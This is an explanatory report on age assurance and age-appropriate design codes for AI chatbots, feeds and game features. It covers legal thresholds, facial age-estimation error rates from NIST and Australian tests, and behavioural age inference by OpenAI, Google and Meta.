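# Age assurance and age-appropriate design codes for AI features in games and social platforms

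## What are age assurance and design codes, and why do AI features need them?

Age assurance is the set of methods an online service uses to establish a user's age, their age range, or whether they are above or below a threshold such as 18. An age-appropriate design code is a set of legal or regulatory standards for services that minors (people under 18) use. It governs a minor's default settings, the data a company may collect, and how the company may use feeds, adverts and chatbots with minors. Both ideas are older than current AI products, but they now apply to AI features in games and on social platforms because models that adapt to the user select or generate so much of what minors encounter there, from the next video to a character's next line.

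A hypothetical 15-year-old joins a social platform and enters a birth date that makes her 19. The platform has a personalised feed, a general chatbot, and AI characters that users can talk to as they would to friends. At first, the false birth date is the only information the company has about her age. A few weeks later, it also has records of whom she follows and when she is online, perhaps some photographs of her, and a chat in which she complained about a chemistry test. None of this proves her age. The company can keep treating her as 19, treat her as a minor on suspicion, or ask her for evidence. If it concludes that she is a minor, it might turn off the personalised feed and withdraw the AI characters. *Age Assurance Rules*, a guide from the Knight-Georgetown Institute (Winecoff and Cooper, 2026), also mentions blocking notifications at night and disabling a chatbot's long-term memory.

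The company's obligations to her depend on where she lives. In Australia she should not have an account, because a minimum age of 16 for social media took effect on 10 December 2025. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) describes Britain's Children's Code as letting the company either treat every user as a child or find a reliable way to tell children from adults. The main US federal law on children's privacy does not cover her, because it protects only children under 13.

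Winecoff and Cooper argue that age assurance only determines which rules apply, and that a law requiring age checks without requiring any protections makes no product safer. If a design code reserves certain protections for minors, a company needs some way to identify them, unless it gives everyone the protected version.

### The AI features at issue

Five kinds of feature matter most:

- Recommendation systems, which choose the next post, video or game from what the user did before.
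- Targeted advertising, which selects adverts from a profile of the user. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, Lueks and colleagues note, a platform may not target adverts by profiling once it "knows with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor.
- Chatbots, from homework helpers to companion chatbots, which people use for continuing social or emotional conversation.
- Game characters whose lines a language model improvises during play.
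- Generative tools, with which users make images, video, voices or game objects.

Lueks and colleagues point out that keeping minors away from harmful material requires classifying both users and content, then matching the two. Films are rated before anyone watches them, but a chatbot's reply doesn't exist until someone asks for it, so no one can rate it in advance. Protecting minors therefore depends more on knowing who is asking than it did with older media. A company could instead give everyone a chatbot suitable for a 12-year-old, but few adults would be happy with it.

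### Four methods, and a parent's permission

The cheapest method is age declaration, in which the user states an age or birth date without any check. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026), a technical assessment also from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, rates the method as highly accurate if the user is honest, but easy to get around.

Age verification checks a user's age against an authoritative record such as a passport. Typically the user photographs the document and then takes a selfie or video to show that its owner is present. This works well for people who have documents, but many minors have none. Lueks and colleagues note that in Germany the legal duty to hold an identity card starts only at 16.

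In age estimation, a model predicts age from a physical trait, usually the face and sometimes the voice or a gesture. It needs no document or name, but it gives only a range of likely ages.

Age inference means deducing a user's age from behaviour, account history, conversation or existing records. Inferring age from behaviour takes time because a new account has no behaviour to analyse. It would not help on the 15-year-old's first day but would help somewhat by her third week.

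Sources classify these methods differently. Lueks and colleagues count a bank's confirmation of a customer's age as verification, because the bank once checked an official document. Rescorla and colleagues call it inference and treat behavioural signals separately. Figures for "age inference" from different sources may therefore cover different methods.

Parental consent is a permission, and it often accompanies an age check without replacing it. A parent can also vouch for a child's age. The weak point is confirming that the adult is the child's parent. Rescorla and colleagues observe that a service can sometimes establish that an adult claims to be the parent, but this does not prove the claim. Winecoff and Cooper would not require services to verify parents' identities. They prefer linked family accounts or settings on the child's device because they think full verification would collect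 identity papers from both adults and minors for too little gain in safety.

Services often use several methods in sequence. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Unpacking Age Assurance*, an infographic from a US think tank, follows a 16-year-old called Miles through an online game. Miles types his birth date and gets into the main game. When he tries to switch on features for players of 16 and over, the game asks for a live selfie. It applies a buffer of three years around the threshold, so any estimate between 13 and 19 is inconclusive, and a 16-year-old whose age is estimated correctly cannot pass on the selfie alone. Miles's estimate falls in that range and he has no driving licence, so he can connect a bank account or school record, or have a verified parent confirm his age. The system then stores a token meaning "verified 16+", deletes the underlying data, and ties the token to his device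 so that a 15-year-old friend who borrows the phone cannot use it.

### The four parts of an age check

The names of methods leave out much of what happens in a case like Miles's. Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026), in *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, reviewed 85 publications and traced 251 age-checking processes through them. They divide each process into the evidence that goes in, the component that evaluates it, the claim about age that comes out, and the decision somebody takes on the strength of that claim. For the 15-year-old, the parts might look like this:

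| Method | Evidence | Evaluating component | Claim | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | False birth date | Rule in the sign-up form | "Over 18" | Full adult account |
| Verification | Her own passport and a selfie | Document check by an outside firm | "Under 18" | Minor's settings |
| Estimation | Selfie | Face-analysis model | "Probably 14 to 19" | Request for more evidence |
| Inference | Weeks of activity | Behavioural model | "Probably a minor" | Minor's settings, with an appeal |

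The phrase "age verification" appeared in 63 of the 85 publications, and researchers used it for everything from inspecting a government document to asking a visitor to tick a box. The publications specified all four parts for only 159 of the 251 processes. They most often left out the decision, even though that is the part that affects the user.

A passport and a tick-box can both produce the claim "over 18", and a platform that receives only the claim cannot tell which one produced it. One study in the review, of online alcohol sales in Estonia, found both kinds of check in a single purchase. The customer ticked a box on entering the online shop, and a courier was supposed to inspect identification at the door.

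Ma and colleagues conclude that a designer should start with the decision, then settle what claim it needs and what evidence could support that claim, and choose the technology last. This seems right for AI features because one platform makes several decisions about the same user, and some matter much more than others. Weak evidence may be enough for silencing a phone at night, where a mistake means an adult gets a few notifications late. Giving a user access to a romantic AI character intended for adults requires stronger evidence. A company that runs one check at sign-up and applies the result to every feature will require too much evidence for silencing the phone or too little for allowing access to the character.

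### Safer defaults and blocking

Rescorla and colleagues sort the uses of age assurance into two groups, safer defaults and blocking. Safer defaults give minors a modified version of a service, such as one with limits on personalised feeds. The researchers place social media, AI chatbots, short video, gaming and search mainly in this group. Blocking keeps minors out of all or part of a service, as gambling and pornography sites must do in many places.

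Blocking minors requires a more accurate age check than giving them safer default settings. A service with safer defaults usually has an account and a long history with the user, so it can start with a guess and correct it as evidence accumulates. A service that blocks minors may have to decide about a stranger within seconds. Its errors are also more serious, because an adult mistaken for a minor gets no access, while an adult placed on a minor's settings can still use most of the product.

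Age checks also affect anonymity differently on the two kinds of site. People visit many blocked sites without an account and have strong reasons to stay anonymous, which an identification requirement prevents. Social platform users have often already handed over their name, contacts and photographs, so an age check reveals less new information about them. This is less true for the many people who use pseudonyms.

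Minors whom a site blocks also have a strong motive to find a way in. Rescorla and colleagues expect less evasion under safer defaults, provided the defaults do not spoil the experience. That condition is especially important for AI features. A teenager may not miss midnight notifications, but she may well miss a chatbot that remembers her, and she could regard a version without memory as a kind of blocking. The distinction between services that block minors and services that give them safer defaults is blurred in other ways too. Australia blocks under-16s from social media, which elsewhere is the standard example of a service with safer defaults.

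### Two kinds of error

An age check has two error rates. The missed-minor rate is the share of minors who pass as adults, and the wrongly-restricted-adult rate is the share of adults whom the check treats as minors. The rates have different denominators, which matters when the two groups differ in size. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot and 1,000 of them are minors. A check that misses 10% of the minors and wrongly restricts 5% of the adults lets 100 minors through and puts 450 adults on the minors' version. A third of the people on that version would be adults, even though the error rate for adults is half the rate for minors.

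Sources name these errors inconsistently. A minor mistaken for an adult is a false negative if the test looks for minors, but a false positive if it looks for eligible adults. Winecoff and Cooper therefore use "false acceptance" and "false rejection" instead. Even these terms depend on whom the gate is meant to admit. For example, the social app Yubo runs separate communities for under-18s and adults, and a false acceptance in the younger community is an adult who was let in.

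*Age Verification Architecture* (Knodel, Scalone and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for the engineers who write internet standards, explains that an operator can usually trade one error for the other. A larger buffer above the age threshold admits fewer minors but turns away more people who are old enough. The draft distinguishes both errors from the case of a person without identity documents, who gets no result from a document check and so isn't counted in its accuracy figures.

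A single accuracy figure is also of little use for judging how well a system classifies users close to the age threshold, who are the hard cases. Ma and colleagues remark that a parent or regulator would first want to know how often a system is wrong about a fifteen-year-old. None of the 85 publications reported that error rate.

### Why 13, 16 and 18

The usual age thresholds come more from policy than from child development. Eighteen is the common age of majority. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can consent on their own to an online service's use of their personal data from age 16, though member states may lower this to 13. Australia also chose 16 for social media. Platforms add their own age bands. Instagram's protections cover users aged 13 to 17, and those under 16 need a parent's consent to loosen some of them. Rescorla and colleagues note that because a band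 has an upper limit as well as a lower one, the service must either store a user's approximate age or keep checking it.

The age threshold of 13 comes from the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). Congress limited the law to under-13s because younger children are especially vulnerable to marketers and may not understand the risks of online data collection, according to *A Guide for Business and Parents and Small Entity Compliance Guide* from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the law. COPPA's basic rule is that a company must notify a parent and obtain verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child. eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, the current text of the regulation, defines personal information to include photographs, voice recordings, facial templates and the identifiers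 in cookies.

The rule applies to commercial services directed to children, and to a general-audience service only if the company has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting information from a child under 13. The regulation does not define the phrase. The FTC explains in *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, a guidance page for businesses, that a company has such knowledge when it asks for and receives information that reveals the age, such as a birth year or the answer to "What grade are you in?" It is less clear whether a company has actual knowledge when a child tells a chatbot her school year without being asked. A general-audience company has no duty to investigate users' ages. If it asks for an age in a neutral way, it may rely on the answer, even a false one, until it learns otherwise.

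This gives companies a reason not to check users' ages. If a 12-year-old claims to be 19, the company has no COPPA duties toward that child until it learns the child's real age, which a good age check would reveal. The check might also collect a child's photograph before any parent had agreed. Julie Dawson of Yoti, which sells age checks and so has an interest in the matter, calls this the "actual knowledge" paradox in IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices*. On 25 February 2026 the FTC tried to ease this problem by issuing an enforcement statement to encourage age verification. The statement followed a January workshop on how companies could use such tools without incurring liability under COPPA, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *FTC Promotes Age Verification in Children's Privacy Enforcement Statement* (2026). The agency also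 plans to review the COPPA rule, whose text still relied on actual knowledge in August 2026.

Congress may move the threshold to 17, as two bills, the Kids Online Safety Act and COPPA 2.0, have proposed. The House passed a children's online safety package in June 2026, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) pointed to a competing Senate measure as an obstacle. Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that a Senate committee unanimously approved its own Kids Online Safety Act on 5 August, leaving the two chambers to settle their differences.

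## How accurately can software judge age from a face?

Software can usually tell a 14-year-old from a 30-year-old from a photograph. It is far less reliable at telling a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, or a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, which is what most age thresholds require. The best algorithms misjudge a young adult's age by a little over two years on average. A service can keep out most minors by accepting only people who look several years older than the threshold, but it must then check many young adults another way.

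### From selfie to decision

The process starts with a selfie or a short video. A liveness check looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera, because a minor might hold up a photograph of an adult. A face detector then finds the face and passes it to a neural network.

Developers train the network on photographs of people whose ages they know. The network estimates an age for each photograph, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's internal settings to bring the estimate closer to the true age. Developers don't write rules about features such as wrinkles or jawlines. Given a new face, the network estimates an age such as 19.3, usually with a margin of uncertainty. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, cites an example from guidance by Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, in which an estimate of 25 with a margin of two years gives a range of 23 to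 27.

As in the example of Miles's online game, the service compares the estimate with a cut-off (the age threshold plus a buffer) and asks for other evidence if the estimate is lower. For a threshold of 18, a common cut-off is 25. This resembles the "Challenge 25" policy in British shops. Under that policy, staff ask for identification only from customers who look younger than 25 (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Age Assurance Data Access Study*, 2026).

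Age estimation is a different task from face recognition, as Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*. Recognition compares two images to decide whether they show the same person, and developers train it on pairs of photographs with identity labels. Age estimation needs one image, which the service can delete after estimating the age, though there is no guarantee that it will. PPC Land describes a 2026 position paper that tested 14 age estimation models and found their internal representations of faces orders of magnitude too weak for identification.

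### Why the average error is not enough

Vendors usually advertise mean absolute error, which is the average gap between estimated and true age, regardless of whether each estimate is too high or too low. If an algorithm puts three 17-year-olds at 15, 18 and 20, the gaps are 2, 1 and 3 years, so the mean absolute error is 2 years. Two of the three would pass a cut-off of 18. The error would also be 2 years if the algorithm put all three at 15, in which case none would pass, or all three at 19, in which case all would.

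Real algorithms show the same problem. In tests by Hanaoka and colleagues, an algorithm from Innovatrics had a slightly lower mean absolute error than one from Cognitec on office portraits of people aged 18 to 24 (2.3 years versus 2.5). But at a cut-off of 25, the Innovatrics algorithm passed 4.8% of 17-year-olds, while the Cognitec algorithm passed 2.7%.

The missed-minor rate depends on how the errors are distributed around the true age. For example, if the errors follow a normal distribution with no bias and a standard deviation of 3 years, the mean absolute error is 2.4 years, close to that of the best real algorithms. Under this assumption, the chance that the software estimates a person of age *a* to be at least *c* years old is 1 − Φ((*c* − *a*)/3), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a point. With a cut-off of 21, a 17-year-old is 4 years, or 1.33 standard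 deviations, below the cut-off, so 9% of 17-year-olds would pass.

| Cut-off (illustrative) | 17-year-old passes | 19-year-old refused | 22-year-old refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 37% | 9% |
| 21 | 9% | 75% | 37% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 98% | 84% |

"Refused" here means that the face check alone does not let the person in. Raising the cut-off from 18 to 25 stops nearly all 17-year-olds, but almost every 19-year-old then needs a second check. More accurate software helps mainly by allowing a lower cut-off. If the errors were half as large, a cut-off of 21 would stop as many 17-year-olds as 25 does in the table, and it would refuse 25% of 22-year-olds rather than 84%.

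### What NIST has measured

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the largest public test. Vendors submit algorithms voluntarily, and NIST runs them on its own servers against about 11 million photographs from four government collections: visa applications made in Mexico, arrest mugshots, border crossings, and portraits from immigration offices. On the visa photographs, the lowest mean absolute error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years in 2024.

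The August 2025 edition of the report by Hanaoka and colleagues covers 33 algorithms and gives missed-minor rates for each year of age. The table below shows five of the algorithms, tested on the immigration office portraits. The rates for minors are averages over both sexes and six regions of birth. The last column is the share of adults aged 18 to 71 who would need a second check.

| Algorithm | Age 14 passes at 25 | Age 16 passes at 25 | Age 17 passes at 25 | Age 17 passes at 28 | Adults challenged at 25 |
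|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (002) | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Regula (000) | 0.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 12.6% |
| Cognitec (000) | 0.3% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 13.9% |
| Yoti (003) | 1.0% | 3.9% | 6.7% | 1.9% | 9.2% |
| Hzailu (001) | 24.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% | 26.3% | 4.8% |

The choice of vendor matters a lot, because a service that bought the last algorithm and used the standard cut-off of 25 would admit half of all 17-year-olds. Even the best rate for 17-year-olds, 1.9%, is several times the 0.4% in the illustration, so large overestimates are more common than they would be if errors followed a bell curve.

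The figures for adults depend heavily on who uses the service. NIST counted every age from 18 to 71 equally, and seven of those 54 ages are below 25. An algorithm that made no mistakes would therefore challenge 13% of these adults, which is about what the better ones do, so the burden comes almost entirely from the buffer. On a game where half the adult players are under 25, roughly half the adults would need a second check.

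Some vendors have more recent results. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, Dermalog had the lowest missed-minor rate at a cut-off of 25 in the results of 15 May 2026, at 1.7%, plus or minus 1 percentage point. The figure appears to refer to 17-year-olds. If so, Dermalog has improved greatly on its previous algorithm, which passed 15.2% of them, but the best rate in the field has barely changed since Idemia's 1.9%.

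NIST updated its results again on 29 July. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* (Singal, 2026) reports that the rankings change with demographics, image resolution, the threshold and the weight given to each age. Different vendors can therefore claim first place on different measures. The US vendor ROC (2026), for example, announced that it led the category for child online safety, which covers ages 13 to 16, and had the lowest average error on mugshots. In the 2025 edition, an earlier ROC algorithm was off by 2.2 years on mugshots of young adults, close to the best result, but by 3.9 years on visa photographs, where Regula and Cognitec were off by 2.6.

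Estimates also vary between images of the same person. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000 in nearly the same pose. Even the most consistent algorithm's estimates had a standard deviation of about two years, and the first six algorithms tested overestimated his age by around five years. In a one-minute video of one of the researchers, talking, smiling and frowning changed the estimate, and thick-rimmed glasses tended to raise it.

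A service that allows retries should account for the greater chance that an underage user will pass. In the illustration, a 17-year-old has a 9% chance of passing a cut-off of 21 at the first attempt. With three attempts, the chance would rise to 25% if the errors were independent. The true increase would be smaller because real errors are only partly independent. Someone who looks young will look young in every selfie. NIST's evaluation excludes interactive sessions in which people can try again.

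### Differences by sex, birthplace and skin tone

Girls pass as adults more often than boys do. Of the 33 algorithms, 30 had a higher missed-minor rate for girls aged 14 to 17 than for boys at a cut-off of 25. For Yoti's most recent algorithm in that edition, the rates were 5.6% for girls and 0.8% for boys. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology found no clear explanation, though unbalanced training data and different patterns of ageing may both contribute.

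Differences by region of birth can be larger still. The Innovatrics algorithm with the good average error passed 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, 1.4% of those born in East Asia, and none of the 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. The samples are small, and the 17% figure has a margin of error of 4 percentage points either way, but sampling error cannot explain a gap that large. The pattern also varies by vendor. Yoti's algorithm passed girls born in East Africa and East Asia at nearly the same rate, 11% and 12%.

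NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and does not try to measure skin tone from the photographs. Hanaoka and colleagues consider measuring it that way technically unreliable. They also expect algorithms to respond to many inherited features besides skin, such as cheekbones, eyebrows and jaw shape.

Because of these gaps, a buffer can protect some groups less than others. A cut-off that misses 3% of minors overall may miss several times that share of girls in one group. Raising the cut-off for everyone would protect that group better but send more adults from all groups to a second check. Setting separate cut-offs by sex or ethnicity would require the company to classify users by those traits, which few people would welcome.

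### Vendors' replies

Vendors argue that NIST's tests overstate their products' errors because the photographs are poorer than those from real use, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*. Yoti's internal tests, which the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology cites, put its mean absolute error at about 1.3 years for ages 13 to 17. NIST's figure for Yoti was around 2 years for ages 6 to 17, on visa photographs. Yoti has answered critics of its in-house testing by pointing to a NIST result of 1.71 years on selfie-like images, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*.

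Image quality affects accuracy. NIST found that algorithms did worse on webcam photographs taken at the border than on office portraits of the same people. The missed-minor rates in the table above come from those office portraits, which were taken with a standard photographic set-up, and the rates may well be worse for a teenager's selfie in a dark bedroom. Yoti's figure of 1.71 years is for white men aged 18 to 30, so it is weak evidence of accuracy for 15-year-old girls.

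### Why 13 and 16 are harder than 18

Children's faces change quickly, so errors in years are smaller for them than for adults. On NIST's visa photographs, the most accurate algorithm was off by about four months for babies under one and by 3.5 years for 30-year-olds. Age thresholds of 13 and 16 might therefore be easier to check than adult ones.

The buffer causes more trouble at a threshold of 13 than at 18, because the people it sends to a second check are teenagers, who often lack the driving licence or bank card that many young adults can show. A buffer of seven years would raise the cut-off to 20, so nearly every teenager the rule is supposed to admit would need a second check.

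A smaller buffer does not solve this. Suppose errors for children have a standard deviation of only 2 years. With no buffer, a 12-year-old passes a threshold of 13 about 31% of the time. Raising the cut-off to 16 reduces that to 2%, but it also refuses 84% of 14-year-olds and 69% of 15-year-olds.

Age bands, which services such as Roblox use to group players, are harder still because an estimate can miss in either direction. In October 2024, Yoti's algorithm had the lowest average error in NIST's test for ages 13 to 16, at 1.88 years, but correctly placed only 57% of that group in the band, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. Newer algorithms have probably improved on this. More recently, though, PPC Land reported that Ofcom still considers current methods reasonably good at separating adults from minors, but thinks far fewer can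 tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old.

### The Australian trial

Australia set a minimum age of 16 for social media, and the government funded a trial of age checks before the law took effect. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British body that certifies age-check products, ran the tests and reported the results in *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025). It tested facial age estimation on school students and on "mystery shoppers", who tried the systems as ordinary customers would. Thirteen vendors took part, and the testers ran more than 27,000 facial image tests, most of them in schools. The best systems had a mean absolute error of 1.3 to 1.5 years.

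The pass rates at particular ages are less flattering. These are the pooled results with the cut-off set at the threshold itself, without a buffer:

| True age | Passes as 13 or over | Passes as 16 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | – |
| 11 | 47% | – |
| 12 | 63% | – |
| 13 | 76% | 38% |
| 14 | 90% | 59% |
| 15 | 94% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 86% |
| 17 | 99% | 91% |

The systems passed 59% of 14-year-olds as 16, so they overestimated the typical 14-year-old's age by at least a year. If estimates were as likely to be too low as too high, fewer than half would have passed. The systems also passed 45% of 10-year-olds as 13, whereas unbiased errors with a standard deviation of 3 years would let through about 20%. A bias like this is easier to correct than random error, because a vendor can recalibrate the model or a service can raise the cut-off. Without either correction, a threshold of 16 admits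 most 14- and 15-year-olds and refuses one in seven 16-year-olds.

The Age Check Certification Scheme says it is a fundamental misunderstanding to expect age estimation to enforce an exact age limit without a buffer or a margin of error. This is a fair defence of the vendors, but it fits poorly with the report's finding that age estimation faces "no substantial technological limitations" in Australia, because the buffer causes the difficulty for teenagers without documents.

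The report has other problems. Its figures for a threshold of 16 leave out two vendors for "consistent poor performance", so they describe only the better-performing vendors. The commentary also contradicts the tables. For instance, it says that a threshold of 13 reliably rejects 11- and 12-year-olds, but in the tables about half of the 11-year-olds and most of the 12-year-olds passed.

The report's advice on buffers also rests on a faulty inference. It recommends that a service with a threshold of 13 admit only people whose estimated age is 16 or more, because systems accept at least 95% of eligible users only from age 16 upwards. But the 95% is how often people who are actually 16 pass a cut-off of 13. A cut-off of 16 would stop more 12-year-olds but also refuse many more 13- to 15-year-olds, and the two tables don't give either rate at that cut-off.

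To compare accuracy across skin tones, the testers grouped participants by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify how skin responds to sunlight. Mean absolute error was 2.55 years for the two lightest types, 2.60 for the middle two and 3.01 for the two darkest. The report judges this acceptable under the "four-fifths rule", a US guideline for detecting discrimination in employment, because no group's error was more than 25% above the average or 20% below it. This is a weak test of fairness for an age check, because average errors don't show how many minors in each group pass as adults. The report also notes more false positives among users with darker skin, and lower accuracy near the thresholds for users who present as female. It found no consistent evidence of worse performance for First Nations users, but the samples were too small to be sure.

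### Too few children's faces

Some of the weakness at younger ages comes from a lack of data. A developer needs photographs of minors labelled with accurate ages to train a model, and a separate set to test it, because a model can do well on faces it has already seen and badly on new ones. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology interviewed vendors, testers, academics and charities about where such photographs come from. Interviewees described datasets of tens or at most hundreds of children, while collections of adult faces now run to millions of people.

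The reasons are mostly legal and financial. The study concludes that consent is the only workable legal basis in the UK for collecting children's facial images, and that a parent or guardian must give it for a child under 13. Consent must also be specific, so a company that collects images for testing may need to ask again before using them for training. Scraping photographs from the web skips the consent process but raises ethical objections, and the ages given for those images are often unreliable.

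One industry participant suggested that a representative test set would need at least 15,000 people at about £50 each, or £750,000 in total. Adding enough images for training would cost roughly ten times as much. Another company looked into building a test collection and gave up because it would have cost several million pounds with no prospect of earning the money back within three to five years. According to the study, there is a case for considering public funding, though it would be preferable to start with a small database.

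The shortage affects both training and testing. A model trained on few faces of 12-year-olds, and very few from minority groups, has little basis for distinguishing 12-year-olds from 14-year-olds. With so little test data, nobody can measure the resulting errors precisely. NIST's figures for the youngest ages come from visa photographs collected in one country, Mexico, and the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology doubts how well NIST's collections represent children in the UK. The Australian trial had only 374 tests of 15-year-olds at the threshold of 16, although identifying that group matters most under the law.

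More training photographs would not remove every error, because people mature at different rates and some 15-year-olds look 18. A testing organisation that contributed to the study said that systems do worse on darker skin in low light, and an academic doubted whether more training data alone could fix this. One image-sharing platform had chosen to use identity documents instead, because it expected face estimates to remain unreliable for people aged 17 to 25. Vendors at the study's workshop wanted a shared training database but did not estimate how much it would improve accuracy.

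## Can a service tell a user's age from behaviour or conversation?

A service has very little evidence of a user's age on the first day, but after a few weeks of activity it can often make a reasonable guess at whether the user is a minor. A chatbot can nearly always identify a minor who states their age. Outsiders can't judge how accurate the guesses are because companies have released so few error rates. Two audits published in 2026 also found that chatbots recognised they were talking to a child but did not change how they responded.

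### Signals, a score and a cut-off

Age inference models sort accounts into two classes, usually under 18 and 18 or over, using whatever the company can observe about them. Some facts almost prove that a user is an adult, such as a bank account opened in 1993, an example from Biometric Update's *Age Inference*. Social platforms and chatbots mostly have weaker signals: the age of the account, the user's contacts, what they watch, when they are online, how they write, and birthday messages from friends that state their age, such as "happy 14th birthday".

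Weak signals of age can be combined into a stronger one. Suppose 10% of a platform's users are minors, so the odds that a random account belongs to a minor are 1 to 9. If 80% of minors but only 20% of adults go quiet during school hours, going quiet then multiplies the odds by 4. If 50% of minors and 5% of adults mention homework, a mention multiplies the odds by another 10. An account that shows both signals has odds of 40 to 9, or an 82% probability of belonging to a minor.

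This arithmetic wrongly assumes that the two signals are independent within each group. A teacher, for example, is offline during lessons and also often talks about homework. A trained model handles such overlaps by learning from examples how signals combine. It still produces a score, which the company compares with a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more minors but also puts more adults on the minors' version. Android Authority reports that YouTube has tried to reassure adults who watch a lot of Minecraft or Roblox videos that its model doesn't consider any type of content in isolation.

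Engineers often describe the results as recall and precision. Recall is the share of minors the model flags, or 100% minus the missed-minor rate. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to minors. It was two-thirds in the earlier example of 10,000 chatbot users, one in ten of them a minor. With the same error rates, precision falls to 15% if the company is looking for children under 13 and they make up 1% of users. Most of the flagged accounts would then belong to people 13 or older, so it makes sense to have a person review each account before the company deletes it.

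### Whose ages does the model learn from?

To train a model, a company needs accounts whose owners' ages it knows. The most plentiful source is the birth dates users typed at sign-up, but these are least reliable for the users the company most needs to find. For example, if a 15-year-old registered as 19, the training data labels their behaviour as an adult's.

False labels also distort testing. Suppose a platform has 9,000 adults and 1,000 minors, and 300 of the minors claimed to be adults. The model flags 5% of the adults and 80% of the minors, including 240 of the 300 who lied. A test that treats declared ages as correct counts those 240 as mistakes, so the share of adults wrongly flagged appears to be 7.4% instead of 5%. A developer who adjusts the model to reduce that figure may make it worse at catching minors who lie, who are the only ones it is needed to find because the others gave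 their real ages.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asked six organisations about their use of such models. Two said they did not use them, and the ICO's *Annex* on profiling for age assurance summarises the other four replies. Platforms train and test their models on information from their own users, and some also compare the results with outside records, such as those of credit reference agencies. Credit records are good evidence that someone is an adult, but few 14-year-olds have them. Appeals probably also provide more evidence about adults than about minors, because adults on restricted accounts have a reason to prove their age and minors on adult accounts do not.

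### The first few days

A model that infers age from activity cannot determine a new user's age immediately. Among the platforms that replied to the ICO, the fastest model for tailoring a user's experience took at least 4.2 days to assign an age, and some models had no maximum time. Light use can delay the result. When the result is inconclusive, most of the platforms use the declared age, though one treats the user as under 18. A 15-year-old who claims to be 19 would therefore have adult settings for at least four days, and perhaps indefinitely if she rarely posts.

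Removing children under 13 works differently, because it often depends on the child admitting their age. Software detects a post such as "I am 10 today!", the ICO's example, and sends the account to a human reviewer. On one platform, reviews could happen within minutes of a report. A child who never mentions an age may go unnoticed for much longer.

### The systems at OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT's consumer accounts on 20 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the account's age, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics of conversation. Predictions can change. If the model predicts that a user is under 18, the account moves into ChatGPT for Teens, which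 has tighter limits on sensitive content.

An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a minor can appeal with a live selfie or a government identity document. An outside firm, Persona, checks the evidence and deletes it within seven days, and OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age. Both behavioural models and face estimation are more likely to mistake a 19-year-old than a 40-year-old for a minor, so the selfie may be least useful to the adults who most need to appeal.

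The only public error rate for this system comes from a press report. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, the model would misclassify about 12 million of them. The error rate came up in a dispute over a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which OpenAI postponed.

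A missed-minor rate is hard to interpret without the rate at which adults are mistaken for minors. Stated age is one of the model's signals, so a false birth date presumably pushes the score towards "adult". If OpenAI's 12% includes minors who gave their true ages, the rate among those who lied is probably higher. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a US organisation that reviews technology for families, said in August 2026 that OpenAI had published neither rate, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were wrongly placed in the teen version and disliked having to give up privacy to get out.

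Google's best-known system is on YouTube, which runs a model alongside the declared age for all US accounts and can overrule the birthday in the account. The signals include the types of videos a user searches for, the categories they have watched and the age of the account. Google's *Understanding YouTube's Age Assurance Protections* lists other places where the model operates, including Australia, Brazil, the UK and the countries of the European Economic Area. For Google accounts generally, Google may also consider whether the user has a payment method on file, and it applies safer settings if it can't confirm that the user is old enough. Most of the ICO's respondents do the opposite when a result is inconclusive.

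When YouTube announced the US version, it said that the approach was "working well" in other markets, but that statement does not give an error rate. The model could make mistakes because it judges an account, which several people may use. Android Authority quotes a YouTube user who had held a Google account for about 20 years, let young relatives watch their shows on it while babysitting, and did not want to hand over identification if the model drew the wrong conclusion.

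Meta draws on the widest range of signals of the three. ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Instagram's system uses posts about birthdays or school, what people like, comment on or linger over, who their friends are, and when they log in. Meta has also said that its AI examines photographs for general visual cues such as height and bone structure, without identifying the person. This blurs the line between inference and estimation, and the model may assess someone other than the account's owner, such as a younger brother. A settlement with US states in August 2026 set goals for how many minors Meta may mistake for adults, so outside auditors will check its error rates.

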